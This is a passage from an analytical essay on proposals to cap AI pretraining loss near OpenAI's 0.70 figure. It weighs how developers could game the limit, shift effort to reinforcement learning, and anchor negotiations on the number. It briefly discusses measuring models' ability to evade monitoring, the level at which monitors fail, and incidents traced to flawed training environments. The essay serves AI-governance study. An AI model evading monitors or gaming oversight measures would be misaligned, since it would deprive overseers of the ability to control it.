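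Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, or train a model they suspect a little further to see whether a hidden ability returns. But a developer might have honest reasons to train a model on something other than predicting the next token, so auditors would have to decide what counts as gaming the limit. Car regulators had to make a similar decision about when tuning an engine for the test became cheating.

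Kaplan also objects that developers forbidden to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice problems and simulated workplaces where models earn rewards. It has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could make models more dangerous at a given level of ability.

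Finally, companies' figures are not comparable. Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare only how steeply the curves fall. How a company splits text into tokens also matters, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, and one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.72. The second model would appear close to Pachocki's range without being any better. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

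### How much a limit would slow progress

Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but not how fast. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the rate for reasoning models whose developers publish the weights. At a given perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast (range 35 to 75 per cent) as the scores of the best such models overall. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web pages.

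If the same is true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers would move people and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models could outperform human AI researchers with later training alone.

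They also warn that developers could keep discovering better pretraining methods during the limit without using them. Progress could then jump when the limit rose or if a rival stole the methods. They support the proposal anyway, partly because companies could improve a rough standard once they had one. That seems right as long as the companies treat it as a first draft. If meeting the limit came to count as having done enough, it could displace the measures that Larsen and colleagues prefer, such as limits on research itself.

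A loss limit has one clear advantage over a compute threshold: it would cover efficient models that the threshold can miss. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, for example, used less than 10^26 FLOP.

### What Kaplan wants to measure

Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: the overall ability of a fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking the first two would at least have given evaluators a chance to distinguish o3 from GPT-4o. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for the third, a doubling of the pace of progress, but the dispute over the factor of 1.97 shows how hard it is to apply.

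This overlaps with two measures Anthropic had already released in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, one of how much research AI does itself and one of how well people oversee AI agents. It is also compatible with Pachocki's essay, which proposed combining perplexity with "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki acknowledged that companies are hard to compare and that progress also happens outside pretraining. The two scientists disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

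Pachocki has since defended his choice in an interview with MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), he said that standard benchmarks are open to interpretation and that developers can game them. That is a fair objection to replacing loss with a benchmark score, and Kaplan's index might have the same weakness. But his argument doesn't address the case of o3 or the risk of pushing developers towards reinforcement learning.

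### What would show that the figures had stuck

OpenAI's figures describe particular models on a particular sample of code, and nobody derived 0.70 or 0.76 from a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. But they are the only figures of this kind available to negotiators, apart from Anthropic's curve, which is on a different scale. There is no reason to expect a limit based on the stated purpose to be 0.70. To set such a limit, negotiators would find the level of ability at which current monitors start to fail, measure the loss of models at that level and add a margin.

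If the figures became a focal point, the first agreed limit would be exactly 0.70, or possibly 0.76, and later agreements and laws would repeat it. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, so it has a commercial reason to prefer 0.70, which would allow it several more months of progress. Larsen and colleagues analyse another natural stopping place, a promise not to go below today's loss. That promise would not require a threshold from Pachocki's essay, but someone would have to record today's loss.

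A limit of 0.70 would be weak evidence by itself, however, because it is an unusually convenient number. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, or one bit per token. Negotiators who had never read Pachocki's essay could reach the limit by rounding on any of these three scales, just as two legislatures thinking in powers of ten could both choose 10^26.

The change to a shared test would better show whether negotiators were copying the number or anchoring on it. Suppose the companies adopt a new sample of ordinary prose, which is harder to predict than code, and OpenAI's model, which scored 0.76 on the old sample, scores 1.10 on the new one. If losses scale in proportion, 0.70 on the old sample corresponds to about 1.01 on the new one. Negotiators who understood the figures would convert them. If they wrote 0.70 into the agreement anyway, they would be copying a number that no longer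 meant the same thing, and they would permit much more capable models than Pachocki had in mind. If they were anchoring, they might convert the figure correctly but still settle on 0.9, pulled partway toward the number they had been discussing for months.

Negotiators could also choose a limit of 0.70 because they trust Pachocki's forecast. Telling the two motives apart would mean waiting until a developer passed 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. If nothing remarkable happened, negotiators who had trusted the forecast should want to move the limit, while those who had used 0.70 as a meeting point would have less reason to. Researchers could test for anchoring sooner by giving safety staff at several companies the same evidence about monitoring and the same loss curve. They would mention a limit of 0.70 to some and 0.60 to others, tell everyone that a computer had picked the figure at random, and ask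 each person to propose a limit.

A published limit could make developers less cautious even without an agreement. A developer whose model had a loss of 0.74 might postpone work on monitoring because the model was "not yet at 0.70", or test a new model lightly because more reinforcement learning had left its loss unchanged. Either would be evidence that people were treating a forecast about one measure as a claim that any model with a loss above 0.70 was safe. The best evidence would be internal documents that cite the figure as the reason, since a developer short of time or money might make the same choices without any published number.

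It would count against the prediction if companies proposed limits scattered widely across the scale, used monitoring experiments to choose a limit far from 0.70, or followed Kaplan and based the first limit on something other than loss. If they never agreed on a limit, that would count against a strong focal point but would be little evidence about anchoring, because a published number can't make companies agree when they don't want to. Companies are also much less likely to settle on a conspicuous option when payoffs are unequal, and a limit of 0.70 would leave the most room to advance for whichever company was furthest behind.

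Early signs are mildly against the prediction. Altman and Brockman set no numerical limit eight days after Pachocki's essay, and Kaplan responded to the figures by asking for more kinds of measurement. But two weeks is very little time, and companies rarely commit to a number at the start of a negotiation.

Another number published that month may be a better focal point. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Dario Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Every company counts days the same way, so a rival could copy the rule without a shared test or an auditor for its training data. Two weeks is also a conventional period, so one matching promise would be weak evidence that the number had become a focal point. A 14-day promise from a company that had found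 it needed a month to test its own models would be stronger evidence.
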